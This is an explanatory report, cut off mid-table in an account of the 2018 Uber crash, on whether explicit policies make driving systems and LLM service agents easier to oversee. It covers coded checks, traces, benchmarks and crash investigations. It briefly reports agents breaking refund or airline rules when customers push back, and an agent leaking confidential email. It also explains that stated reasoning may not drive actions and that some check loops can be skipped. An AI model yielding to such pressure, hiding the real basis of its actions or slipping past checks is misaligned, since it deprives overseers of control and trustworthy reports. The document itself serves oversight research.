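# Does making an agent's policy explicit make it easier to oversee?

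## Explicit policies and what an overseer does with them

An agent's policy is whatever determines its next action. In a self-driving car, the policy turns camera images, speed and route into steering and braking. In a customer-service program built on a language model, it turns a conversation and some customer records into a reply or a refund. Engineers can leave the whole policy inside a trained neural network, as numerical weights that people cannot read directly. They can also put part of it in a form that people can inspect, such as separate modules, coded rules, a workflow graph or a stated plan. A policy is explicit if it has at least one such part. Whether an explicit policy is easier to oversee, as engineers commonly expect, depends on what the overseer has to do and on how the readable part connects to the action.

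In decision theory, a policy is a function π that gives the probability π(a | h) of each possible next action a, where h is everything the agent has observed so far. The whole history matters because the agent rarely sees the full state of the world. For example, a parked van may hide a child, or a customer may not mention when a parcel arrived. Companies also use the word "policy" for their written rules, such as refund terms, which an agent's policy may or may not follow.

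An overseer is any person, institution or program that predicts, checks, corrects, diagnoses or certifies an agent.

### A car approaching a child at the roadside

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) describes a street with a school on the right and a school bus waiting on the left, just after lessons have ended. The road ahead is clear. On a motorway, a car could simply drive on, but here a child may step out between parked vehicles, and even the speed limit may be too fast.

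In an end-to-end design, one jointly trained network maps sensor data to a trajectory or a control command. Training uses the error in the final output to adjust every layer, including those that receive the raw images. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) that this in principle lets the network find whatever internal representation best suits the whole driving task. If the car slows down outside the school, an observer sees only that it slowed. The output doesn't show whether the network responded to the child, the bus or the brake lights of the car in front.

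A modular design splits the work, typically into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception lists a pedestrian standing still one metre from the kerb. Prediction gives, say, a 20% chance that the pedestrian enters the lane within three seconds. Planning produces a trajectory that passes the spot at 20 km/h, and control turns that trajectory into braking. Each part passes its result to the next in a defined format, the interface. In simplified notation, a = control(plan(predict(perceive(h)))). An engineer can read every result passed on and change one, e.g. by moving the pedestrian half a metre, to see whether the plan changes. But the planner never receives what the interface leaves out. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that object detectors typically pass on only a box and a class label, and "pedestrian" carries less information than "child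 whose school has just closed for the day".

Hybrid designs combine a learned driving system with some inspectable intermediate outputs, or put a separate checker around it. The line between hybrid and end-to-end systems is loose. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many systems labelled end-to-end keep occupancy maps, object representations and safety filters. They count as end-to-end because their training couples all of these around the final driving behaviour. An overseer can therefore learn little from the label alone about how much of a system is open to inspection.

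### A service agent deciding on a refund

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts through tools over many steps. At each step, the model reads a prompt containing its instructions and the conversation so far, then produces a message or a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to look up or change something. The software runs the call and adds the result to the prompt for the next step.

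An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its inputs, outputs and tool calls. OpenAI's developer documentation describes such traces, which store each tool call beside its result. In a sample record from *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a customer asks for a refund. The record contains the request, the path of a file of refund rules, and the reply that the order falls outside a 14-day window, but it does not establish that the agent based its reply on the file. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) observes that a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on. A trace also covers only one run, whereas a policy applies to situations that have not yet arisen.

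*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated shop where a customer wants to return a tablet bought with a gift card and have the $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The written rules allow a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. In a standard agent, the rules, the order record and the conversation all sit in a single growing prompt. The model must find the payment history and apply the right rule in the same computation that produces the tool call. If the call names the Mastercard, an overseer can see that it is wrong, but not whether the model missed the payment record, misapplied the rule or gave in to the customer.

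Uddin and colleagues move two parts of this outside the model. A ledger stores every record the agent has looked up, each at a fixed address. The order's entry shows its status, its items and how the customer paid. Before any call that would change the shop's data, a coded check compares the call with the ledger and returns "allow", "revise" or "block". In the run they describe, the model proposed the Mastercard. The check found that card neither in the order's payment history nor among the customer's gift cards, so it removed the call and returned the reason. The customer complained but accepted the gift card, and the second call went through. The model still chose the tools and conducted the conversation. Developers wrote the 12 retail conditions by hand, and any rule they leave out is still left to the model.

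### Three degrees of explicitness

The loosest form of explicit policy is text that describes a decision. A vision-language-action model, which takes in images and outputs both text about the scene and a trajectory, may write that a pedestrian is about to cross. A service agent may write out a plan before it calls a tool. Prompt instructions also belong here, because nothing forces the model's next call to match them. Salesforce, which sells software for building service agents, warns developers that a prompt instruction to "always run" an action is a suggestion, whereas a directive in its scripting language is code.

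A structured intermediate output has fields with fixed meanings, such as the pedestrian's position or the order's payment method. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, similarly distinguishes textual chains of reasoning from identifiable structures that organise information before the final decision. Fields are easier to check than sentences because a program can compare a reported position with a second sensor's reading without interpreting prose.

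However, an explicit structure does not necessarily influence the agent's action. If the planner receives only perception's list of objects, the list is a binding structure, because perception can affect the action only through it. If the planner also receives the network's internal features, the list the engineer sees may be a descriptive structure, which accompanies the action and may or may not affect it.

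Rules that code enforces are the strictest degree. For the car, a checker could reject any trajectory that passes too fast and too close to a detected pedestrian. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, the software keeps the transfer action off the model's list of tools until a validation variable is true, so the model cannot call it early. Kharrat and van Leuken, two product managers at Salesforce, divide the same range into six levels of control. At the first level, an agent chooses freely among described actions. The next four add written instructions, data sources, stored variables and coded actions, and the last uses scripted paths, which they credit with "absolute precision".

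That is the vendor's description, and the company's own technical guidance gives reason to discount it. When developers mark an action's output for direct display, the cycle ends early, and any check placed after the model's reasoning never runs. The system in *Think Before You Act* (2026) sends a suspect record-changing call back to the agent at most twice, then executes the next proposal without another check. An overseer therefore needs to know when the code applies a rule as well as what the rule says.

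### Four jobs of an overseer

Before an agent is used, the overseer wants to predict how it will behave. For a car driven by an end-to-end system, the overseer has to run many test scenes and generalise from them. The coded refund check supports a stronger prediction, that no refund to an unlisted card will pass as long as the ledger is correct and the check runs. It doesn't help the overseer predict whether the agent will offer a refund to a customer who deserves one.

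While the agent is in use, the overseer checks its actions and stops bad ones. Outside the school, only a program can do this in time, but a refund can wait for a clerk to check it. Automatic checks on tool calls can also be fast. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for one system that inspects calls before they run.

When a self-driving car fails to slow down for a child, engineers have to find the cause. If the perception log doesn't contain the child, they start with the perception module. If it does, but the forecast had the child standing still, they look at the prediction module. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats this ability to pinpoint a faulty module as the main advantage of modular pipelines. The fault is not always this easy to locate, because a small perception error can grow as it passes through prediction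 and planning, and the module that visibly fails may not be the one at fault.

The overseer's remaining job is to justify the system to a third party, such as a regulator, a court or an injured person. Salesforce says that "the agent decided" will not satisfy a compliance review. Ullrich and colleagues explain that fixed interfaces between driving modules let engineers assure each module separately and update one without re-examining the whole car. They add that this approach reaches its limits as modules increasingly depend on one another in both directions, because the loop as a whole can behave incorrectly even when every value crossing an interface is permissible.

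Nian and colleagues divide audit mechanisms into inspection before deployment, interception during use and reconstruction afterwards, and argue that none of them is enough alone. An overseer who inspects an agent before deployment cannot observe what it will later do, and one who reconstructs its behaviour afterwards has only the evidence that was recorded. If a written rule requires a manager's approval but the log has no field for approvals, the overseer cannot tell from the log whether the agent complied. An outsider also needs assurance that nobody has altered the log.

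An explicit policy can help with one of these jobs while helping little with another. For example, the refund check stops a payment to the wrong card but leaves a developer almost as uncertain as before about why the model proposed it.

### Two conditions for useful explicitness

An explicit part of a policy helps with these jobs only if the agent's behaviour depends on it and an overseer can find errors in it.

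Reliance is the degree to which behaviour changes when the content of the explicit part changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's sentence about slowing for a pedestrian as a "double promise" that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of it. In the paper's notation, the model generates reasoning c from the scene x, and then a trajectory a from both, with probability p(a | c, x). The promise can fail because x is still available at the second step, so the trajectory can follow the images and ignore the text. In a strict pipeline the second step would be p(a | c), and the scene could affect the trajectory only through the reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) concludes that current driving models produce their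 reasoning alongside the trajectory rather than as a cause of it. Reliance has no merit on its own, since a car that faithfully follows a mistaken sentence drives worse.

Finding errors depends on the overseer as well as on the structure. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. One fault was a refund issued without the required eligibility check. The amount could still be right and the final reply was identical, so a judge that read only the request and the reply could not detect the fault. When Mohammadi showed a language model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. A smaller model given the same steps and instruction flagged 99% of all the faulty runs but also every clean one, so its flags did not help separate faulty runs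 from clean ones.

A refund can satisfy either condition without the other. Suppose the shop's code releases money only when a field named "eligible" is true, and a language model fills in the field after reading the conversation. The code relies completely on the field, since changing it changes the outcome. But a supervisor who sees only the field can't tell whether the model read the delivery date correctly. Salesforce advises developers never to let the model set such a variable. The system in *Think Before You Act* avoids part of the problem by having code compute dates and amounts from the records. A second model still answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer requested the action, and a "no" counts only when that model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. Anyone can read the rule that combines the answers, but they still can't see how the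 model reached each answer.

Suppose the agent writes, "Delivered 20 days ago, the window is 14 days, so the customer is eligible." Any clerk will spot the mistake. But if the tool call draws directly on the conversation instead of on this sentence, correcting the sentence won't stop the refund. A correct sentence may do more harm, because the clerk may approve the agent's reasoning that the order is too old while the agent issues the refund anyway.

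In both versions, the supervisor has something tidy to read and sign. The supervisor's confidence comes from the form of the explicit part, so it would be just as strong if the content were wrong or had no effect. This false sense of legibility is worse than opacity if it leads the supervisor to stop testing what the agent does.

### How far the comparison with cars extends

These designs have long competed in driving. In 1989 ALVINN, a small neural network, steered a vehicle from camera and laser images, but for decades most engineers still built pipelines by hand. NVIDIA's PilotNet revived learning to steer from camera images in 2016, and UniAD later organised perception, prediction and planning around the final plan. In 2024 Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12 replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network, and vision-language-action models have since added written reasoning.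 Nebot and Berrio Perez, writing in 2026, consider the shift decisive by 2024–2025. Ullrich and colleagues, writing the same year, still describe the prevailing architecture as modular, with learned components inside the modules.

The questions from driving research apply to LLM agents better than the numerical results do. A car has momentum, so a checker that rejects a trajectory must have a safe alternative ready, whereas a checker for software can usually delay an action such as a refund. Researchers can also measure in metres how far an edited sentence moved the car's path, but there is no equally natural way to measure the distance between two tool calls.

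The driving task is narrow as well. Its outputs are essentially steering and speed, while an LLM agent may delete files, send messages or make payments, and each new tool adds possible actions. Customers can also argue with an LLM agent. Uddin and colleagues found airline agents that broke the written rules by changing flights after a customer pushed back.

Serious crashes leave physical damage and, in some countries, lead to a public investigation, but an LLM agent's failure may leave no evidence outside a company's own logs. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that wrongly emails confidential information to someone, who complains the next day. They write that in most deployed systems, nobody could then establish with confidence what happened, whether the agent had complied with the rules, or who was responsible.

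## What interfaces between modules cost a self-driving car

Critics of modular designs argue that readable interfaces make a car drive worse, because errors build up from stage to stage and every interface discards information. Defenders answer that a modular system needs far less data to reach a given level of safety. Researchers have tested parts of this dispute, but few of their experiments vary only the modularity.

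### Compounding errors and lost information

Suppose perception, prediction, planning and control each give a correct result 99% of the time, they fail independently, and any one failure makes the final action wrong. The whole chain is then correct 0.99⁴ ≈ 96.1% of the time, so it fails almost four times as often as a single stage.

Real pipelines depart from both assumptions. A planner that keeps a wide margin can tolerate a half-metre error in a pedestrian's position, and a detector that misses a child in one frame may find the child in the next. Failures also cluster, since low sun may cause both perception and prediction to fail in the same scene. If all four stages failed in the same scenes, the chain would still be right 99% of the time. Without interfaces between modules, an end-to-end network still has to locate the child and anticipate what the child will do, but joint training lets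 later layers learn to compensate for the typical mistakes of earlier ones.

An interface can lose information even when no module malfunctions. Suppose the perception module detects a shape at the roadside and gives a probability of 0.6 that it is a parked vehicle and 0.4 that it is a pedestrian about to step out. The planner assigns a penalty of 100 to hitting a pedestrian, 1 to braking and 0 to driving past a parked vehicle. If it receives both probabilities, it calculates an expected penalty of 0.4 × 100 = 40 for continuing, so it brakes. If it receives only the more likely label, "vehicle", it calculates an expected penalty of 0 and drives on. With these penalties, braking is right whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1%, but the label stays "vehicle" until that probability reaches 50%.

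Engineers can repair this interface by passing on both probabilities, which a person can still read. The example is therefore an argument against narrow interfaces, not all interfaces. A complete repair is harder because position, speed, heading and intention are also uncertain, and these uncertainties depend on one another. In the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier path whenever it changed her label.

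### The data argument for modules

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) makes the best-known theoretical case for modules. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua both worked at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems, so they had a commercial interest in its conclusion.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start with the amount of data needed to test a self-driving car. Suppose the car may fail in at most a fraction ε of situations. Telling a system that fails at rate ε from one that fails at rate 2ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because with far fewer the tester will probably see no failure from either. If ε is one in a billion, even the worse system fails only about once in 500 million examples. They expect training such a system end to end to take several orders of magnitude more data than testing it.

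Modules allow a different calculation. In their example, the car hits another vehicle only if a vehicle is in a dangerous position (event z₂) and the detector misses it (event z₁). The probability of this failure, g, is

P(g) = P(z₂) · P(z₁ | z₂).

They then assume that P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ P(z₁), meaning that the detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than vehicles in general. They justify this by arguing that dangerous vehicles are close and so easier to detect, and that a camera is more likely to capture an unusual vehicle at the roadside than directly ahead. This gives P(g) ≤ P(z₁) · P(z₂), and engineers can estimate both factors from ordinary driving.

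A radar that works alongside the camera adds another probability to multiply. In general, if T failures must all happen, and each is at most c times as likely once the earlier ones have happened as it is on its own, the probability of all T is at most c^T times the product of their separate probabilities. For three failures with a probability of one in a million each and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

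The gain is large even with limited data. Suppose three detectors must all miss a vehicle before the car hits it, and none of them misses a vehicle in ten million examples. With c = 1.1, the theorem bounds the collision probability at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ with 95% confidence. A tester who only counts collisions and sees none in the same examples can bound the probability at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

Nearly all of this gain comes from assuming that the detectors fail almost independently. If two detectors each miss one vehicle in a million and fail independently, both miss the same vehicle once in 10¹² cases. If they share half of their misses, e.g. because of dense fog, both fail 500,000 times as often. To check the assumption from data alone, a tester would need about a million of the first detector's misses, and collecting those takes about 10¹² examples. The argument was meant to avoid collecting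 that much data, so the assumption has to rest on engineering knowledge, such as the fact that radar doesn't need daylight.

The decomposition must also list the ways the car can fail. The bound for the whole system adds up the listed failures, plus a term for crashes that happen when every listed part has worked. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this term is close to zero and give a burst tyre as an example. The term would also cover a crash caused when perception detects a pedestrian but labels them as a vehicle, unless engineers had listed that error.

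The compounding argument is based on multiplying success rates, because a chain works only if every stage does. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead consider a set of safeguards that must all fail, so they multiply failure rates. A real car has both chains and redundant safeguards, so neither calculation is enough to show which design is safer.

Their proof also concerns how much data a tester needs to bound failures, although the paper presents its result as one about training. Later theory studies learning directly. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) analyses learning a process that runs one function T times in a row. If the training examples show every intermediate step, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with T. If they show only the final answer, it can grow in proportion to T. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs an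 opposite case, in which two steps always lead to the same final answer. A learner of final answers then needs no examples, while a learner of the single step may need arbitrarily many. Driving modules are different functions rather than one repeated function, so these theorems apply only by analogy. By that analogy, labelled intermediate outputs save data when the plan depends on them, but learning them can waste effort on detail the plan never uses.

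### Whether better perception means better driving

Engineers who test a perception module alone need a score that predicts how the car will drive. Standard scores count correct, missed and false detections. Philion, Kar and Fidler object in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) that such a score treats a false detection of a car directly ahead much like one 30 metres behind.

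Researchers trained a neural planner on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore, and ran it twice on each test scene, once with the true objects and once with a detector's output. Each run gives a probability distribution over the car's future positions. Their metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, summed over the next few seconds, which is zero if the detector's errors leave the plan unchanged. When they deleted five vehicles from each scene, the metric penalised the deletion more if the vehicles were close or fast, while the nuScenes Detection Score, a hand-designed standard, hardly changed. They also showed online workers 75 scenes in which the two metrics ranked different sets of errors as more dangerous, and 79% of the 730 answers matched the planner-based metric. However, the workers judged two-second animations, and some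 of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared the scores with driving performance in the CARLA simulator. They took eight detector designs, each at two stages of training, and ran each of the 16 resulting detectors with the same tracker, planner and controller. The nuScenes score had a correlation of 0.85 with driving performance and 0.91 with the number of collisions. For plain average precision, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.90. Two planner-based measures had lower correlations, from 0.65 to 0.78, but they used the distance between plans in metres rather than Philion and colleagues' divergence.

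The two findings are compatible. A car whose detector makes fewer errors will usually drive better overall, so a standard score can rank detectors while revealing little about whether a particular error is dangerous. Schreier and colleagues also used a single planner and gave it the true lane and traffic-light data. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) explains that planner-based scores for the same perception output may change when the planner changes. Engineers who approve a perception module with one planner therefore can't assume that its errors will be equally harmless with another.

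### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, a system receives recorded data and proposes a trajectory, which is compared with what the human driver did. Whatever the system proposes, the next frame shows the road from the human's position. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the proposed trajectory, and the next input shows the result. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay in which the traffic does not react to the car.

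The clearest demonstration that the two tests disagree comes from Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Their simplest planner, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), follows the centre of its lane and sets its acceleration by one formula:

dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

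Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the safety margin. An engineer sets the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ by hand. The formula is about as explicit as a driving policy can be. The car accelerates until it nears its target speed or the gap shrinks to the margin.

Dauner and colleagues extended the Intelligent Driver Model into a planner called PDM-Closed. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates the resulting 15 proposals for four seconds each, and picks the one that scores best for safety, progress and comfort. If the chosen proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard. They also trained PDM-Open, a small network that receives the lane centre and the car's own recent motion, but no information about other road users.

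| Planner | How it works | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, ignores other traffic | 54 | 86 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |

PDM-Open, the network that ignores all other traffic, had the best open-loop score, while the planner that drove best had one of the worst. Dauner and colleagues attribute this to open-loop tests penalising safe choices that differ from the human's, such as taking another lane, and missing small errors that compound. In one of their scenes, PDM-Open stays close to the human's path at first, then extrapolates its own deviations and leaves the road.

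Adding learned corrections to PDM-Closed's plans doubled its open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing the car's manoeuvres. The corrections applied only after the first two seconds of each plan, and the simulated controller doesn't use that part.

These results compare hand-written planners with learned ones, but they don't show whether interfaces between modules reduce performance. The simulator supplies the true positions of all objects and a detailed map, so no planner in the table had to handle a faulty or lossy perception module. PDM-Closed also chose its trajectories with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring formula, and it cannot change lanes.

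*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented UniAD as a way to combine joint training with readable modules. Its modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy and planning exchange learned vectors called queries, and the whole network is trained for the final plan. Engineers can still read the objects, maps and forecasts it produces. UniAD clearly outperformed earlier systems on nuScenes, but *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had yet demonstrated it in closed loop.

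OpenDriveLab's slides, *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, include a scene in which the detector misses an object but the planner still attends to it. This lets the planner recover from a perception error, but it also makes the detector's readable list of objects weaker evidence for an overseer, because the planner may have attended to an object that isn't on the list.

### Who leads the benchmarks

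As of late 2026, researchers compare driving systems mainly on the following tests, which differ in what input the system receives and whether its actions affect what happens next.

| Benchmark | What the system receives | What follows its plan |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, closed loop | True objects and a detailed map | The car drives for 15 seconds; traffic replays its recording or reacts |
| NAVSIM, version 1 | One real sensor frame | A program scores a single four-second plan against replayed traffic |
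| NAVSIM, version 2, hard set | Real views, then rendered views from shifted positions | A second stage tests whether the system recovers |
| Bench2Drive | Simulated sensors in CARLA | New sensor input after every planning step |
| HUGSIM | Camera images rendered from reconstructed real drives | New images after every step, often with added cars |

*Lao Siji* (2026) treats NAVSIM as an open-loop test, while *DriveZero* (2026) calls it pseudo closed-loop. *PlanWAM* (2026) points out that a single NAVSIM plan cannot show errors that build up over time.

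DriveZero was the first end-to-end system to beat the human driver's score of 94.8 on NAVSIM's main test set, and it also took first place on the hard set in September 2026. The human score is the metric's rating of the recorded human trajectory, not a measure of human skill. In Dauner and colleagues' tests, a replay of the human's drive scored 80 in reactive traffic, 12 points below PDM-Closed. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes NAVSIM's first version as largely saturated because the best systems all exceed 90.

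*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compares planners on nuPlan. The top scorer is Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, with a rule-based refinement step added. It scores 94.3 on a standard scenario set with replayed traffic and 92.9 with reactive traffic, compared with 89.9 and 82.8 without the refinement. PDM-Closed, now three years old, is close behind at 92.8 and 92.1. *CarPLAN* (2026) reports that its planner beats other learned planners on nuPlan, but it also assumes perfect perception.

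The HUGSIM ranking depends on the version of the simulator. On the same 436 scenarios, a learned world-action model called WA-JEPA leads with 44.9 out of 100. Another learned system, TerraTransfer++, scores 54.7 on a different version, but it receives the end point of the recorded route as its goal. UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 across versions, so Look treats such comparisons as indicative only.

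Bench2Drive has no comparably clear leader. It covers 44 types of scenario in full closed loop, so it resembles driving more closely than NAVSIM does, but *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) is about pitfalls in Bench2Drive's protocol.

End-to-end systems lead these rankings where the input is camera images, and planners that combine learning with rules lead where the simulator supplies perfect perception. The rankings therefore don't show that one architecture is better overall. Because nuPlan supplies perfect perception, it doesn't test the part of the task in which an interface might lose information.

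### Attempts to isolate the effect of modularity

To measure how much an interface worsens driving, researchers would need to train two systems of equal size on the same data and sensors, then test both in closed loop. One planner would receive only the network's readable outputs, and the other would also receive its internal features. None of the published comparisons described here does all of this.

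Look's experiment comes closest to measuring how interfaces between modules affect driving. It keeps UniAD's trained perception fixed and replaces only the planner. UniAD's own planner attends to the network's internal features. The 16 textbook planners read UniAD's detected objects, forecasts, occupancy predictions and road masks, plus the car's own motion and a navigation command. All the planners return six waypoints to the same controller, so any difference in driving comes from the planning side. Look tuned the textbook planners on nuScenes and used the same settings on HUGSIM.

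Nine of the 16 planners scored higher than UniAD's planner. The best one first searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimises steering and speed against the forecast positions of moving cars. It raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8, with the largest gains against stationary cars (18.8 points) and oncoming ones (17.8). The two planners drove at nearly the same speed in the scenarios where the gain was largest, so caution alone doesn't explain the improvement. There was no gain when another car steered at the vehicle, because UniAD did not forecast the turn.

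In this case, a hand-written planner with a readable interface drove better than a learned planner with access to more information. Any information the interface discarded hurt driving less than the weaknesses of UniAD's planner did. The result covers one model from 2023, and WA-JEPA scored higher than the best textbook planner on the same scenarios. Look also used the output of a perception system that had been trained jointly with a learned planner, so the combination is not a conventional modular system. HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which may favour planners that swerve around obstacles.

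The swap also shows how much a readable interface helps diagnose crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look could attribute those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not tell whether perception or planning caused the crashes. Running the planners on the simulator's true object positions would help separate those cases, but Look has not yet done so.

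*UniTeD* (2026) compares a system with separate perception and planning to a unified one that uses the same kind of planner. The unified system does better on NAVSIM, which supports the claim that joint training reduces losses between modules. NAVSIM scores only a single plan, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage persists over a whole drive.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) removes much of UniAD's modular structure and the hand-labelled data it needs. Its system reduced the collision rate at three seconds from 0.71% to 0.43% in open-loop tests and ran 3.4 times as fast. But it also changed what the network learns from, so we can't credit the improvement to the missing modules alone.

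*PARA-Drive* (2024) observed that nobody had systematically analysed which modules an end-to-end self-driving car needs or how to connect them. Its study led to a design that runs the modules in parallel, is nearly three times as fast, and keeps the readable outputs. However, if planning runs beside the readable modules instead of after them, part of the speedup comes from reducing their outputs to descriptions that no longer constrain the plan.

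Small design choices can matter as much as the architecture. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) changed only UniAD's planning stage and tested it on a small development set for Bench2Drive. The original scored 45.12. Outputting the path separately from its timing raised the score to 56.44. A new training objective lowered the score to 40.50 with the old planning head (the last part of the network) and raised it to 59.44 with a new one. A 19-point gap between two systems could therefore come from the planning head alone. Guan and colleagues likewise cite the ThinkTwice system as evidence that the capacity of the planning stage can limit driving performance.

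*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) now uses one protocol to test both planners that receive the true state of the scene and systems that use sensors, but the two groups still receive different inputs. In an October 2026 review of the field, Kapse still found too few studies that compare the designs directly. Both camps conclude more than the measurements so far support. Nobody has established that modularity lowers performance by a fixed amount. The measurements show that some interfaces lose information that matters, that joint training can recover part of it, and that a good hand-written planner can still more than make up for the loss.

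### What developers deploy and why

Developers' accounts add experience that benchmarks lack, but each company is defending a product, and none of the accounts below includes a controlled comparison.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, gave the company's reasons in an October 2025 talk, transcribed as *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). Elluswamy called the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and said it can lose critical information because carrying uncertainties through the whole system is hard. Elluswamy makes the same objection in a post on X, reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, and offers joint training as the remedy. The vehicle label example illustrates the same problem, though passing on probabilities would partly address it.

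Elluswamy's other main reason is that values are hard to specify. In one of Tesla's scenes, the car can drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. People can see at once that the oncoming lane is the better choice, but engineers struggle to write down how to weigh driving through a puddle against the risk of an oncoming car. A learned planner behind a conventional interface could also address this problem, so this reason doesn't by itself justify removing the interface.

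Tesla gave up a benefit that overseers value when it dropped explicit modules, which Elluswamy said the company had used because they were "so much easier to debug". Engineers can still prompt the new network to output objects, road boundaries or an explanation in words, but Elluswamy described these outputs as auxiliary and said that only the control actions matter in the car. These outputs are descriptive structures, and their value to an investigator depends on how closely they track what drives the action.

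Waymo, which operates robotaxis, has also moved away from many small modules. Developers used to commonly build separate modules for pedestrians, tracking cars and traffic lights, an arrangement Waymo now calls "modular spaghetti" and considers impossible to maintain at scale. The company prefers a few large models that learn from data which information is relevant, but it rejects a single black box and adds an independent validation layer. Waymo says its safety data validate this approach, but the cars also use lidar, radar and detailed maps, so the safety record isn't enough to determine how much the architecture contributes.

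According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's system has three main parts. One turns sensor data into objects, another uses a vision-language model to interpret the whole scene, and a third combines their outputs to choose an action. Waymo trains all three together. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-CEO, said that no fixed list of variables is enough for good driving, so the network learns how to represent each object. Engineers can still check whether the first part finds every object it should. A learned representation may keep information that a hand-written label would lose, but it is harder for engineers to read.

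General Motors describes a similar compromise. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, argues that modular systems need little data and are easy to validate but adapt poorly to new places, while pure end-to-end systems have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In GM's design, shared encoders feed perception decoders, which produce object tracks and maps that people can read. The trajectory generator receives these outputs and the encoders' internal features, and separate guardrails then act on the trajectory. Agarwal expects this design to make faults easier to trace. But because the generator also receives internal features, an engineer who finds the tracks correct still hasn't ruled out a fault in its inputs.

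Cost also influences these choices. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Phil Koopman, professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that end-to-end training lets companies employ fewer people to label objects and fewer programmers to connect modules. He considers it attractive for getting the first 90% of a robotaxi service working, but dangerous for safety. Mauricio Muñoz of AI Sweden told Yoshida that finding where an end-to-end system went wrong is "just short of impossible".

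Bosch keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning, and lets training adapt the interfaces between them. Yoshida reports that when an audience member in Vienna asked how interpretable the adapted interfaces are, Bosch's Mathias Pillin either had no good answer or did not understand the question. Koopman suggested adding a data structure in the middle of the system that would let people "wiretap" what passes between its parts, but no company had yet published detailed plans for one.

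## What crash and defect investigations could reconstruct

Engineers recommend modular designs most often for diagnosing what went wrong after a crash. Four American cases from 2018 to 2026 show how much explicit parts helped investigators, and whether anyone had used those parts beforehand to try to prevent the failure. The cases involve two federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes non-binding recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can seek a recall, which for a self-driving car usually means a software update.

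### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. Its software had separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out what each module produced in the last seconds before the crash, using records and a playback that Uber supplied.

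| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
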